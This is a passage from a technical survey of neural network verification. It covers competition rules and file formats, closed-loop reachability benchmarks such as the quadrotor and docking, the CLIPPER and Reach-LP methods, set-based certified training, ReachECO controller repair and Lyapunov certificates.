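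Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which runs networks stored in the common ONNX format. The output tolerance described earlier still applies.

Specifying which software to use makes the judgement repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another implementation could still give a different answer very close to the boundary. The rule also applies only to counterexamples. A tool that reports a proof doesn't have to submit one that others can check, although the organisers hope to require this eventually.

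Software bugs can matter more than rounding. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, a new tool whose developer discovered late that a bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each.

### One standard format and one missing

Network verifiers also have a common specification language, VNN-LIB. Its first version had no precise grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The format also could not express some properties, so benchmark designers changed the networks instead. For one benchmark, they added a connection that copied the inputs to the output, because the specification had to compare the two. For another, about power grids, they built the trigonometric constraints into the network.

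VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports nonlinear operations and specifications that involve several networks. Parsers are available in languages including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track had a version in the new format, and four in the extended track used only that format.

Closed-loop verification has no equivalent standard file format. ARCH-COMP distributes its plants in plain formats such as MATLAB functions, and participants extract the differential equations from them. It describes the specifications in a text file. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file that would record the feedback connection, the control period and the property. For the pendulum, the file would also have to specify whether the motion is continuous or follows Euler steps, because the verification result depends on it.

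## The twelve-state quadrotor: scale, splitting and one graph for the whole loop

The pendulum has two state variables and TORA has four. ARCH-COMP's quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has twelve, and its starting set is several times as wide in each direction that varies. In 2026 one tool proved the specification in half a minute and another took almost an hour. A third proved it only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of those directions.

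### Fifty steps to a steady height

The twelve variables are the drone's position, velocity, three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) and the rates at which those angles change. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons sets the thrust and two torques. Each position and velocity coordinate starts between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and their rates start at zero. The altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control steps, and stay there.

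The specification concerns only the altitude h, but the other variables affect it. In the equations that Sasaki and colleagues give, the altitude changes at the rate

ḣ = v₁ sin θ − v₂ sin φ cos θ − v₃ cos φ cos θ,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the velocities along the drone's own axes, φ is the roll angle and θ is the pitch angle. In level flight, only v₃ matters. Once the drone tilts, its forward and sideways velocities also change its altitude. The tilt depends on the torques, which the network computes from the state.

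CORA proved the specification in 33.4 seconds and reported no splitting. CROWN-Reach split each position coordinate into eight intervals and the forward velocity into two, which divided the starting set into 1,024 parts. It took 3,466 seconds, even though it analysed the parts in parallel. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full starting set, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. JuliaReach found a proof when all six coordinates started between −0.004 and 0.004. A year earlier, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported the same splits for CROWN-Reach and the same small set for JuliaReach, with similar times.

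### What splitting costs

JuliaReach's smaller set has one hundredth of the original width in six directions, so covering the full starting set would take a trillion boxes of that size. Analyzing them one after another, at 9.5 seconds each, would take about 300,000 years.

| Variables split | 2 parts each | 8 parts each | 100 parts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 100 million |
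| 6 | 64 | 262,144 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 4,096 | 69 billion | 10²⁴ |

CROWN-Reach limited the number of parts to 1,024 by splitting the coordinates unevenly. Each part took about 3.4 seconds of elapsed time. At that rate, the run would have taken about ten days if all six coordinates had been split into eight.

Judging by the coordinates CROWN-Reach split, the linear bounds on the network were probably a major source of looseness. The three positions do not appear on the right-hand side of the equations of motion, so they influence the later motion only through the network. Narrower position ranges would therefore tighten the bounds on the network but not, directly, those on the plant's equations. The velocities do appear in those equations, yet CROWN-Reach split only one of them, and only once.

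The number of parts a tool needs depends on more than the number of state variables. The attitude control benchmark, which models a rotating rigid body, has six state variables, each starting in a range 0.01 wide. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it in less than eight seconds, with no reported splits. The double pendulum has four state variables, but each starts in a range 0.3 wide. With one of its two controllers, CROWN-Reach needed 225 parts and 67 seconds, JuliaReach needed 72 parts and 825 seconds, and CORA returned "unknown".

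Finding a counterexample avoids this growth because one starting state is enough. The airplane benchmark has twelve state variables, like the quadrotor, but its specification is false. The same three tools each found a violation in less than seven seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and needed seven control periods.

### Small controllers and long loops

The competition's controllers have at most a thousand neurons, which makes them far smaller than the networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The quadrotor's controller has only 192 hidden neurons, but unrolling the control loop over 50 steps gives 150 hidden layers and 9,600 neurons, interleaved with 50 copies of the plant.

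CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, involves more control steps. The specification requires the cart's position, the pole's angle and the angular velocity to be within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to follow 500 steps. CORA proved the specification in 227 seconds, but only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

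Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. If an enclosure grew by 1 percent too much at each step, it would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500. The quadrotor's case is not this simple, because shorter steps should each add less error, but the specification leaves almost no room for error to build up.

The other unsolved benchmark is a spacecraft docking with another. Its plant is linear and has four state variables, and its controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons. The specification limits the speed according to the distance d between the spacecraft:

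speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054d, for 40 seconds.

Sasaki and colleagues blame this specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set also leaves very little margin. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, so the smallest distance is about 99, where the speed limit is 0.403. Both velocity components can reach 0.28, for a speed of 0.396. An enclosure that overestimated this speed by 2 percent would cross the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of each velocity component, which raises the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205.

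CORA's difficulty was instead that its reachable set grew explosively while the simulated trajectories remained stable. Such a set would also fail a linear speed limit, so the nonlinear specification cannot fully explain the difficulty.

### Putting the controller's bounds into the plant

A tool can avoid some splitting by preserving the link between the state and the control input. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, do this with Reach-LP, a method for discrete-time plants of the form

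xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c.

Linear bound propagation encloses the controller between two linear functions of the state. To bound one coordinate of xₜ₊₁ from above, Reach-LP replaces each control input with its upper function if that input has a positive coefficient, and with its lower function otherwise. The result is a linear function of xₜ, and a short formula gives its maximum when xₜ lies in a box.

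In the small example from the TORA case, the plant is x′ = x + u and x lies between −1 and 1. If the bounds show that u is within 0.1 of −0.5x, Reach-LP gets x′ ≤ 0.5x + 0.1, which is at most 0.6. Using only the range of u would give an upper bound of 1.6.

Everett and colleagues measured the effect on a plant with two state variables, position and velocity, whose controller had ten ReLUs. They compared the area of each computed set with the area of the smallest box around sampled states. An error of 34 means that the computed set was 35 times as large as the box.

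| Method | Network and plant | Parts | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of u from CROWN | separate | 1 | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | together | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | together | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 1 | 42.6 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 16 | 670 s | 12 |

The first two rows use the same kind of bounds on the network. Substituting those bounds into the plant, instead of passing on only a range, reduced the error by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time.

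Reach-SDP, an earlier method, uses semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation that gives tighter bounds. Everett and colleagues report that Reach-LP was five times as accurate in 1/150 of the time, but in that comparison Reach-LP used 16 parts and Reach-SDP used one. When both methods use 16 parts, Reach-SDP is more accurate and Reach-LP is about 2,500 times as fast.

Reach-LP also handled a six-variable quadrotor, computing 12 steps in 0.11 seconds, and a space station model with 270 variables, which took about 25 seconds. Both plants are linear in the state, whereas the competition's quadrotor model has sines, cosines and products of state variables. Everett and colleagues extended the method to polynomial plants, but the bounds were looser. Reach-LP starts each step from the previous enclosure, so error builds up over many steps, which they list as an open problem.

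### One mixed-integer program for the whole loop

*OVERT* handles nonlinear plants by enclosing each nonlinear function between straight segments. Where a function curves upward, secants (segments joining two points on the curve) lie above it and tangents lie below. For x² between −1 and 1, the secants through −1, 0 and 1 give the upper bound |x|, and the tangents at −0.5 and 0.5 give the lower bound |x| − 0.25. More segments give tighter bounds, and OVERT places their endpoints to minimise the area between the bounds and the curve.

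Once both the plant and the network are piecewise linear, a mixed-integer program can represent them together. For a ReLU y = max(0, x) whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the program uses a variable z that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

These constraints force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. Other binary variables select the segments that enclose the plant. The solver can then maximise or minimise a state variable over all the pieces at once, which preserves the dependencies between the network and the plant.

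*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertPoly, which extends the approach to functions of several variables. OvertPoly places a grid over the variables, computes a lower and an upper value at each grid point, and joins these values with flat pieces over triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

The binary variables limit the size of the problems these tools can solve. The tools also require a piecewise linear controller, so they can't handle the quadrotor's, which uses sigmoids. The airplane's controller uses ReLUs, but the airplane's program was too large for both OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, the tool based on OVERT.

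CROWN-Reach bounds the controller's output between linear functions, as Reach-LP does, and combines these bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant. It needs no mixed-integer program and handles sigmoid activations and continuous-time dynamics. The network bounds can run on a GPU, but the Taylor models run on CPUs.

### CLIPPER's graph

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, uses OvertPoly's grids but replaces the mixed-integer program with the methods of a network verifier. It unrolls the loop into a single computational graph and propagates linear bounds backward through both the controller and the plant.

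This requires a pair of linear bounds for each nonlinear term in the plant. CLIPPER chooses a slope a, then shifts the lower line down until it lies below every lower value on the grid, and the upper line up until it lies above every upper value. In one dimension, with grid points p, lower values L(p) and upper values U(p), the offsets are

b_L = min (L(p) − ap) and b_U = max (U(p) − ap).

The bounds are sound for any slope, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

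Take x² on the grid −1, 0, 1, with the secants and tangents above. The lower values are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, and the upper values are 1, 0 and 1. With a slope of 0, the bounds are −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0, the right half can use a slope of 1, which gives

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x.

The gap falls to 0.25. Such a split tightens every plant term that depends on the variable and also narrows the controller's input.

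The full algorithm is a branch and bound over this graph:

1. Start with one subproblem that covers the whole starting set, and compute linear bounds for every nonlinear term.
2. Take a subproblem and bound the property with a backward pass.
3. If the bounds prove the property, discard the subproblem. If a search finds a counterexample, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, score the possible splits by how strongly the bound depends on each variable or neuron, and split the one with the highest score.
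5. Add the resulting subproblems to the list, and return to step 2 until none remain.

A split can divide the starting set, fix the state of a neuron or divide the range of a state variable at an intermediate step. With the last kind, CLIPPER could treat trajectories with a positive angle at step 15 separately from the rest, without knowing in advance which starting states lead to them.

### Boxes first, then whole stretches

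By default, CLIPPER computes reachable sets one step at a time. At each step, it runs branch and bound twice for each state variable, once for the upper limit and once for the lower limit. These limits form a box, which is the starting set for the next step. A twelve-variable system over 50 steps needs 1,200 of these runs.

If a box fails the specification, CLIPPER recomputes it symbolically, with one backward pass through all the earlier steps. This keeps the dependencies that the boxes discard.

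However, the symbolic bounds still depend on the boxes. CLIPPER needs a range for the inputs of each nonlinear term before it can draw lines around the term, and those ranges come from the step-by-step pass. If the boxes are very wide, the lines will be loose. So when CLIPPER splits an intermediate state, it restarts the step-by-step pass from each part to get narrower ranges for the later steps.

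### Ten instances and six proofs

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, using Euler steps for every plant. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking instances.

Four of the instances have false specifications, for which "solved" means only that the tool computed a complete sequence of sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications treated as true, and CORA proved five, so CLIPPER's lead is smaller than in the headline figures. Both tools proved the two that involve a navigating robot. The table shows the other six, with a dash where a tool was inconclusive.

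| Problem | States | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60 s | 10 s | – |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | – |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 79 s | 3,941 s | 13 s | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | unsupported | – | 20 s | 2.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | unsupported | – | – | – |
| Docking | 4 | – | unsupported | – | – | – |

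CLIPPER was faster than the mixed-integer programming tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, on every instance they supported. OVERTVerify took four and a half hours on the unicycle. *Polyhedral Enclosures* had reported that OvertPoly performed better than CORA, but here OvertPoly was nearly 300 times slower on both TORA and the unicycle.

The TORA result does not match the problem as the paper describes it. The paper lists an Euler step of one second. With that step, the cart's position after three steps is

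2(x₂ − x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃) + 0.1 sin x₃′,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are starting values and x₃′ is the arm's angle after one step. In the starting set, x₂ − x₁ is at most −1.2, so the position is at most −2.1. This breaks the limit of −2 whatever the controller does. Five tools reported success, so the experiment probably used a shorter step than the one listed, but the published description cannot support the proof.

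The comparison with the continuous-time tools should also be read with caution. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified it to advance the plant by Euler steps instead of its usual integration. The modified version was inconclusive on cruise control, TORA and the unicycle, all of which the original had proved in continuous time within 11 seconds. They did check every tool's settings against its competition scripts and rerun CORA with settings tuned to each benchmark.

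Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the larger systems to the computational load of its representation. The Euler dynamics or the test setup may also have contributed, because in the 2026 competition CORA proved the continuous versions of attitude control and the quadrotor in 5.2 and 33.4 seconds.

CLIPPER's quadrotor test was also easier in one respect, because it required the altitude to enter the goal range at some step but not to stay there. Even so, the result was inconclusive.

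### Where to split

To test the value of intermediate splits, Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER with and without them, stopping each run at 96 subproblems.

| System | Splits | Time | Volume of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle car | starting set only | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle car | starting set and later states | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | starting set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
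| Attitude control | starting set and later states | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Intermediate splits reduced the volume by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control. If the reductions are spread evenly over the four and six dimensions, the sets are about 8 percent narrower in each direction. The runs with intermediate splits took 15 to 25 percent longer, and the experiment does not show how much the version without them would have gained from the same extra time.

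A second test compared ways of enclosing the plant. The unicycle's equations contain terms such as v cos θ, the product of its speed and the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER encloses each such term as a whole, while a standard network verifier bounds the cosine first and then the product. After 15 steps, the standard approach gave a set less than a third the volume of CLIPPER's, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. The looser enclosures therefore save time that CLIPPER can use for more splits.

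CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split on any of the competition's benchmarks. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were undecided during the first step-by-step pass, so splitting them would have gained little. Most of the error came from the plant. Neuron splitting is central to verifying image classifiers, but it is of little use for these small controllers.

Akinwande and colleagues say CLIPPER's main limitation is its box-shaped sets, because the wrapping effect makes it split more often. CORA, which uses more flexible sets, had the smallest sets at the final step on six of the 12 instances, while CLIPPER had the smallest on two.

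## The navigation robot: training controllers that are easier to verify

The closed-loop tools described so far are designed to enclose a given controller's behaviour more tightly. Developers can also train a controller whose behaviour is easier to enclose. ARCH-COMP's navigation benchmark tests this with two networks of equal size that steer a robot round an obstacle, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. In 2026 CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

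### One robot, two controllers

The robot has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v. Sasaki and colleagues give its equations as

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = u₁, v̇ = u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ lie between −1 and 1. Every 0.2 seconds, a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs sets both. The robot starts at rest with heading 0 and with x and y between 2.9 and 3.1. Six seconds later, after 30 control steps, x and y must both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The obstacle fills the square from 1 to 2 in each coordinate, so it blocks the straight line from start to goal.

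| Tool | Standard controller | Parts | Set-trained controller | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | recursive splitting | 2.3 s | none reported |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 640 | 22.5 s | 25 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | – | 7.6 s | none reported |
| immrax | no result | – | 32.6 s | 225 |

The proof from immrax again assumes continuous feedback.

The second controller seems easier to verify for other tools as well as CORA, even though its training method comes from the Munich group that develops CORA and uses ordinary zonotopes, which are closely related to the polynomial zonotopes in CORA's closed-loop analysis. CROWN-Reach encloses networks with linear bounds and still needed far fewer parts for the second controller. But the benchmark has only one network of each kind, so some of the gap could be due to chance in training.

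### Training on a box of inputs

The idea began with image classifiers. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on single examples, where the loss is a number that is high when the network answers wrongly. Adversarial training searches near each example for an input with a high loss and trains on that input too. Certified training instead computes the loss from a bound that covers every input near the example.

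Interval bound propagation gives the simplest bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how it bounds the same score margins that a verifier checks. Training then uses the worst case within the bounds instead of the network's actual output. The bounds are ordinary formulas in the weights, so gradient descent can improve them.

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training relies on interval bounds. These bounds are loose, but training can make them tighter. The earlier example ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) equals 1 for every x between −1 and 1, yet interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3]. A network with output weights of zero and a bias of 1 computes the same function on this range, and its interval is exactly [1, 1]. Both networks have the same loss on single inputs,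 but a loss on the interval bounds favours the second.

Loose bounds can also harm training, because the loss then penalises outputs that the network never produces. SABR, a method from 2023, reduces this problem by propagating a smaller box inside the neighbourhood.

### A loss for a whole set

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, enclose the outputs in a zonotope and penalise its size directly. Their loss is

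(1 − τ) L(c) + (τ/ε) ‖G‖,

where L(c) is the ordinary loss at the zonotope's centre c, ε is the half-width of the input box, and τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The size ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs.

For a single linear neuron y = wx, an input of x₀ ± ε gives a zonotope with centre wx₀ and generator wε. The zonotope's size is |w|ε, so the penalty is τ|w|. Reducing the penalty makes the neuron respond less strongly to changes in its input.

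The gradient of this loss is itself a zonotope. Its centre moves the output towards the correct answer. Its generators are proportional to G, so a descent step on the output set would shorten every generator by the same proportion. The method passes this gradient set backward through the network. A linear layer multiplies it by the transposed weight matrix, and a nonlinear layer also accounts for how its slope and error interval depend on the incoming range. The gradient for a weight matrix is then

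c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ,

where c and G describe the set entering the layer and c′ and G′ the gradient set at its output. The first term has the same form as in ordinary training, and the second carries the information about the set's size. Earlier certified training used a single gradient, taken at the worst case within the bounds.

Koller and colleagues compared four training methods on small convolutional networks. The first number in the table is the percentage of test images classified correctly, and the second is the percentage for which a single zonotope pass, without splitting, proved that the network gives the correct label under every allowed change. TRADES is a standard form of adversarial training.

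| Images | TRADES | Interval bounds | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 0 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| House numbers | 91.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 28.1 / 0 | 9.6 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

Set-based training preserved more accuracy than the interval methods on all four datasets, but it yielded the most proofs only on the digits. The single verification pass also puts SABR at a disadvantage, because its developers verify their networks with branch and bound.

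A network can resist attacks well and still be very hard to enclose, so the zeros for TRADES do not mean that those networks are easy to fool. On the digits, the TRADES network had the lowest Lipschitz constant of the four, which limits how fast its outputs can change, yet its computed output sets were about 150 times as large as those of the set-trained network.

### The same penalty in a control loop

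*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to controllers. It starts from a standard method with two networks. The actor chooses an action, and the critic Q estimates the total future reward of taking that action in the current state. Ordinary training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

The set-based version surrounds each state s with a box of half-width ε and passes it through the actor as a zonotope. In its simpler form, training maximises

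Q(s, c) − (η/ε)(ln d₁ + ln d₂ + …),

where c is the centre of the resulting action set, dᵢ is the width of its range for action i, and η is a weight. Because of the logarithm, halving a width improves the objective by the same amount whether the width was large or small. A second form also passes sets through the critic and penalises the spread of its estimates.

In a closed loop, smaller action sets slow the growth of the reachable set at every step. Suppose the plant is x′ = x + 0.2u and a tool keeps only the range of u, not its link to x. If the ranges of x and u have half-widths r and kr, the next half-width of x is (1 + 0.2k)r. Over the navigation task's 30 steps, the set grows 237-fold with k = 1 and 17-fold with k = 0.5, so halving the action range at each step makes the final set 14 times narrower. Tools that preserve the link between x and u avoid much of this growth, but their error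 intervals can build up in a similar way. Narrower sets also tend to leave fewer ReLUs undecided and so require less splitting, which took most of the time on the twelve-state quadrotor.

Wendl and colleagues used CORA to compute a lower bound on the reward each controller earns when its state readings contain errors. They could verify set-trained controllers with errors up to nine times as large as they could for controllers trained by the other methods. Adversarial training did not improve this lower bound over standard training, even where it helped against the attack used in training. On the navigation task, NNV also verified only the set-trained controller, in 32 minutes.

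On that task, training with sets in the actor alone took 1.9 times as long as standard training, and using sets in both networks took 5.3 times as long. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, even the actor-only version took nearly eight times as long. No existing tool could compute Hopper's reachable sets, so the only evidence of its controller's robustness comes from simulated noise and attacks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses similar zonotope calculations to train and verify a safety certificate at the same time.

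### Repair after a failed proof

Set-based training shapes the whole controller before anyone attempts a proof. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the analysis from a failed proof to find where the controller must act differently. The harmful action may come many steps before the violation. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop by the time braking becomes the obvious choice.

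ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called policy cells, and assign one action to each. Kresse and colleagues build theirs from small logic tables that gradient descent can train. The repair has five steps:

1. Propagate boxes of states forward until one might enter the unsafe set or a region already known to lead there unavoidably.
2. For each failing box, look for another action that keeps the next step safe.
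3. If there is none, go back one control step and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Repeat as needed.
4. Choose one action per cell so that the repairs work together, staying close to the original controller.
5. Verify again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If ReachECO returns a controller, it has proved that controller safe over the stated horizon. Otherwise it returns "unknown", which may mean that none of the actions it tried gives a safe repair, or that the enclosures are too loose to prove a repair safe.

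In the first experiment, a car approaches a slower vehicle ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never cause a collision, however long they ran. With full braking as the only alternative action, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 percent of the policy. In another set of runs, it was given a wider choice of actions and the exact set of states that made a collision unavoidable, and it took two seconds on average and changed 8.2 percent. Given the same set of states, a loop that alternated retraining and verification took 25 seconds and changed 96.9 percent.

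The second experiment used the spacecraft docking system that no tool at ARCH-COMP verified from the full starting set. ReachECO proved three controllers safe until they docked, over more than 850 steps and from a larger starting region. One needed no repair, one needed changes to five cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. The three runs took between 15 and 65 minutes. However, these controllers apply a constant action in each cell, unlike the competition's tanh network, so ReachECO never has to bound a network's output.

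The third experiment used a modified navigation task with two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulations, but its computed reachable set touched an obstacle at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. Simulated trajectories almost never visited some of those cells. The repair may have removed rare collisions or only compensated for loose enclosures.

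All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main remaining challenge. The ReLU controllers in the ARCH-COMP navigation benchmark have no policy cells, so ReachECO cannot repair them in their present form.

### Easier to verify, or less capable?

A controller can reduce the size of its action set by responding less to its state. In the earlier example with x′ = x + u, the controller u = −0.5x halves every deviation at each step. The controller u = 0 minimizes the penalty because its action set has zero width, but it leaves every deviation unchanged.

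Wendl and colleagues report a milder form of this drawback. Their most robust quadrotor controller moves more slowly and reaches its target height later than the others. Controllers trained this way can also get less reward than standard ones when the state readings have little or no error. The loss can be much greater for classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the set-trained network's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than the TRADES network's.

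But a less capable network is not always easier to verify. When Koller and colleagues raised τ from 0.1 to 0.3 on the digits, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 96.6 percent and the share of verified images from 94.0 to 88.9 percent. Repair can also improve performance. In the car-following experiment, ReachECO raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, though the original controllers were unsafe and so had room to improve.

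ARCH-COMP's double pendulum has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller. Two tools verified the first, and three found violations by the second, which has to meet tighter limits. These results provide little evidence about set-based training, because the limits differ and the designers trained both controllers by imitation rather than on sets.

In the navigation benchmark, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal. The set-trained controller is therefore easier to verify and still does the task. However, the task barely tests whether a controller can correct errors. Every starting state has the same heading and speed, so a fixed sequence of commands would move the whole starting square without changing its size. The square is 0.2 wide and the goal is 1 wide, so a fixed sequence could meet the specification if the path from the square's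 centre cleared the obstacle by more than 0.1 in each direction and ended within 0.4 of the goal's centre in each coordinate. The quadrotor is a better test because it has to reach the same height from starting points up to 4 metres above or below that height, which a fixed sequence cannot do.

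## Lyapunov functions checked by a network verifier

Most of the closed-loop proofs described so far cover a limited time, such as 20 seconds for TORA and 5 seconds for the twelve-state quadrotor. A drone that has to hover until its operator calls it back needs a guarantee with no time limit. A Lyapunov function can provide one without following any trajectory. It assigns a number to each state, and if that number shrinks at every step, the system settles. Checking this requires considering only one step from each state in a region, so a network verifier can do it.

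### The trouble with an endless horizon

A tool that computes the reachable sets R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on proves nothing about the steps after the last one it computes. It can stop early only if a new set falls inside an earlier one. For example, the loop x′ = 0.5x maps the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so no trajectory that starts in the first interval ever leaves it. But a tool can miss this if its enclosure is too loose. In the TORA case, chaining two exact tools made the computed set for this same loop grow by half at every step. Even with exact sets, a safe system may keep reaching new states forever.

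A ReLU controller in a loop with a discrete-time linear plant forms a piecewise-linear map that is applied at every step. Whether the state reaches a target within 1,000 steps is decidable, because the unrolled network has a finite number of linear pieces. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable for piecewise-linear maps in general. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon proved in 1994 that this holds even for maps of two variables. Their maps simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The two variables store the two halves of the machine's tape as digits, and multiplying or dividing a variable by a constant moves the tape. The state reaches the target exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

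Loops of ReLU networks are no easier. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already built universal computers from recurrent networks whose activation is linear between 0 and 1 and constant outside that range. This activation equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so two ReLUs can compute it.

These results mean that no method can settle every loop, but checking a simpler condition can still settle many of them. A function that satisfies such a condition is called a certificate.

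### From one step to all of them

Let g be the closed-loop map, so that xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ), and let x* be an equilibrium, a state that g leaves unchanged. A Lyapunov function V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. For some κ between 0 and 1, it also satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

at every x in a region S that no trajectory leaves. Applying the inequality at x₀, then at x₁ and so on gives V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗV(x₀). The right-hand side tends to zero, so the state tends to x*. The argument never needs to know which states the trajectory visits, because the inequality holds at all of them. S is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to x*.

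In continuous time, with ẋ = f(x), the condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x). The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory.

A barrier function h proves safety instead of convergence. It is at least zero on a set of safe states and negative outside it, and wherever h ≥ 0 it satisfies

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0.

Along a trajectory, h then stays at or above h(x₀)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Suppose ẋ = 1 − x and x must not exceed 1. With h = 1 − x, the rate of change of h is −h, so the condition holds with α = 1. A state starting below 1 approaches 1 without crossing it.

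### A test on a box

α,β-CROWN, the linear-bound verifier from the image-classifier case, checks inequalities over boxes, but S usually has curved sides. Older methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box B, then took the largest level set of V that fitted inside B. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, point out that this demands a decrease even at states the final guarantee does not cover. They define S as the states in B with V(x) < ρ and test whether every x in B satisfies

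V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

If x is in S, the first alternative is false, so the second must hold. The next state is then in B with V below ρ, so it is also in S. Therefore no trajectory leaves S, and V decreases at every step.

The new test can also certify a larger region than the older method. In an example from the paper, the loop is x′ = 0.9x with two state variables, V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is a square. The new test certifies the whole square, while the older method certifies only the largest disc inside it, which covers 79 percent of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8 percent of the box.

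Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) note in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* that many logical formulas can be rewritten as a single inequality f(x) > 0. For example, "A > 0 or B > 0" means the same as max(A, B) > 0. For these tests, the verifier usually splits the ranges of the state variables rather than the neurons.

The test can also allow for disturbances. Li and colleagues give a version in which a disturbance w may raise V by at most ψ(w):

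V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

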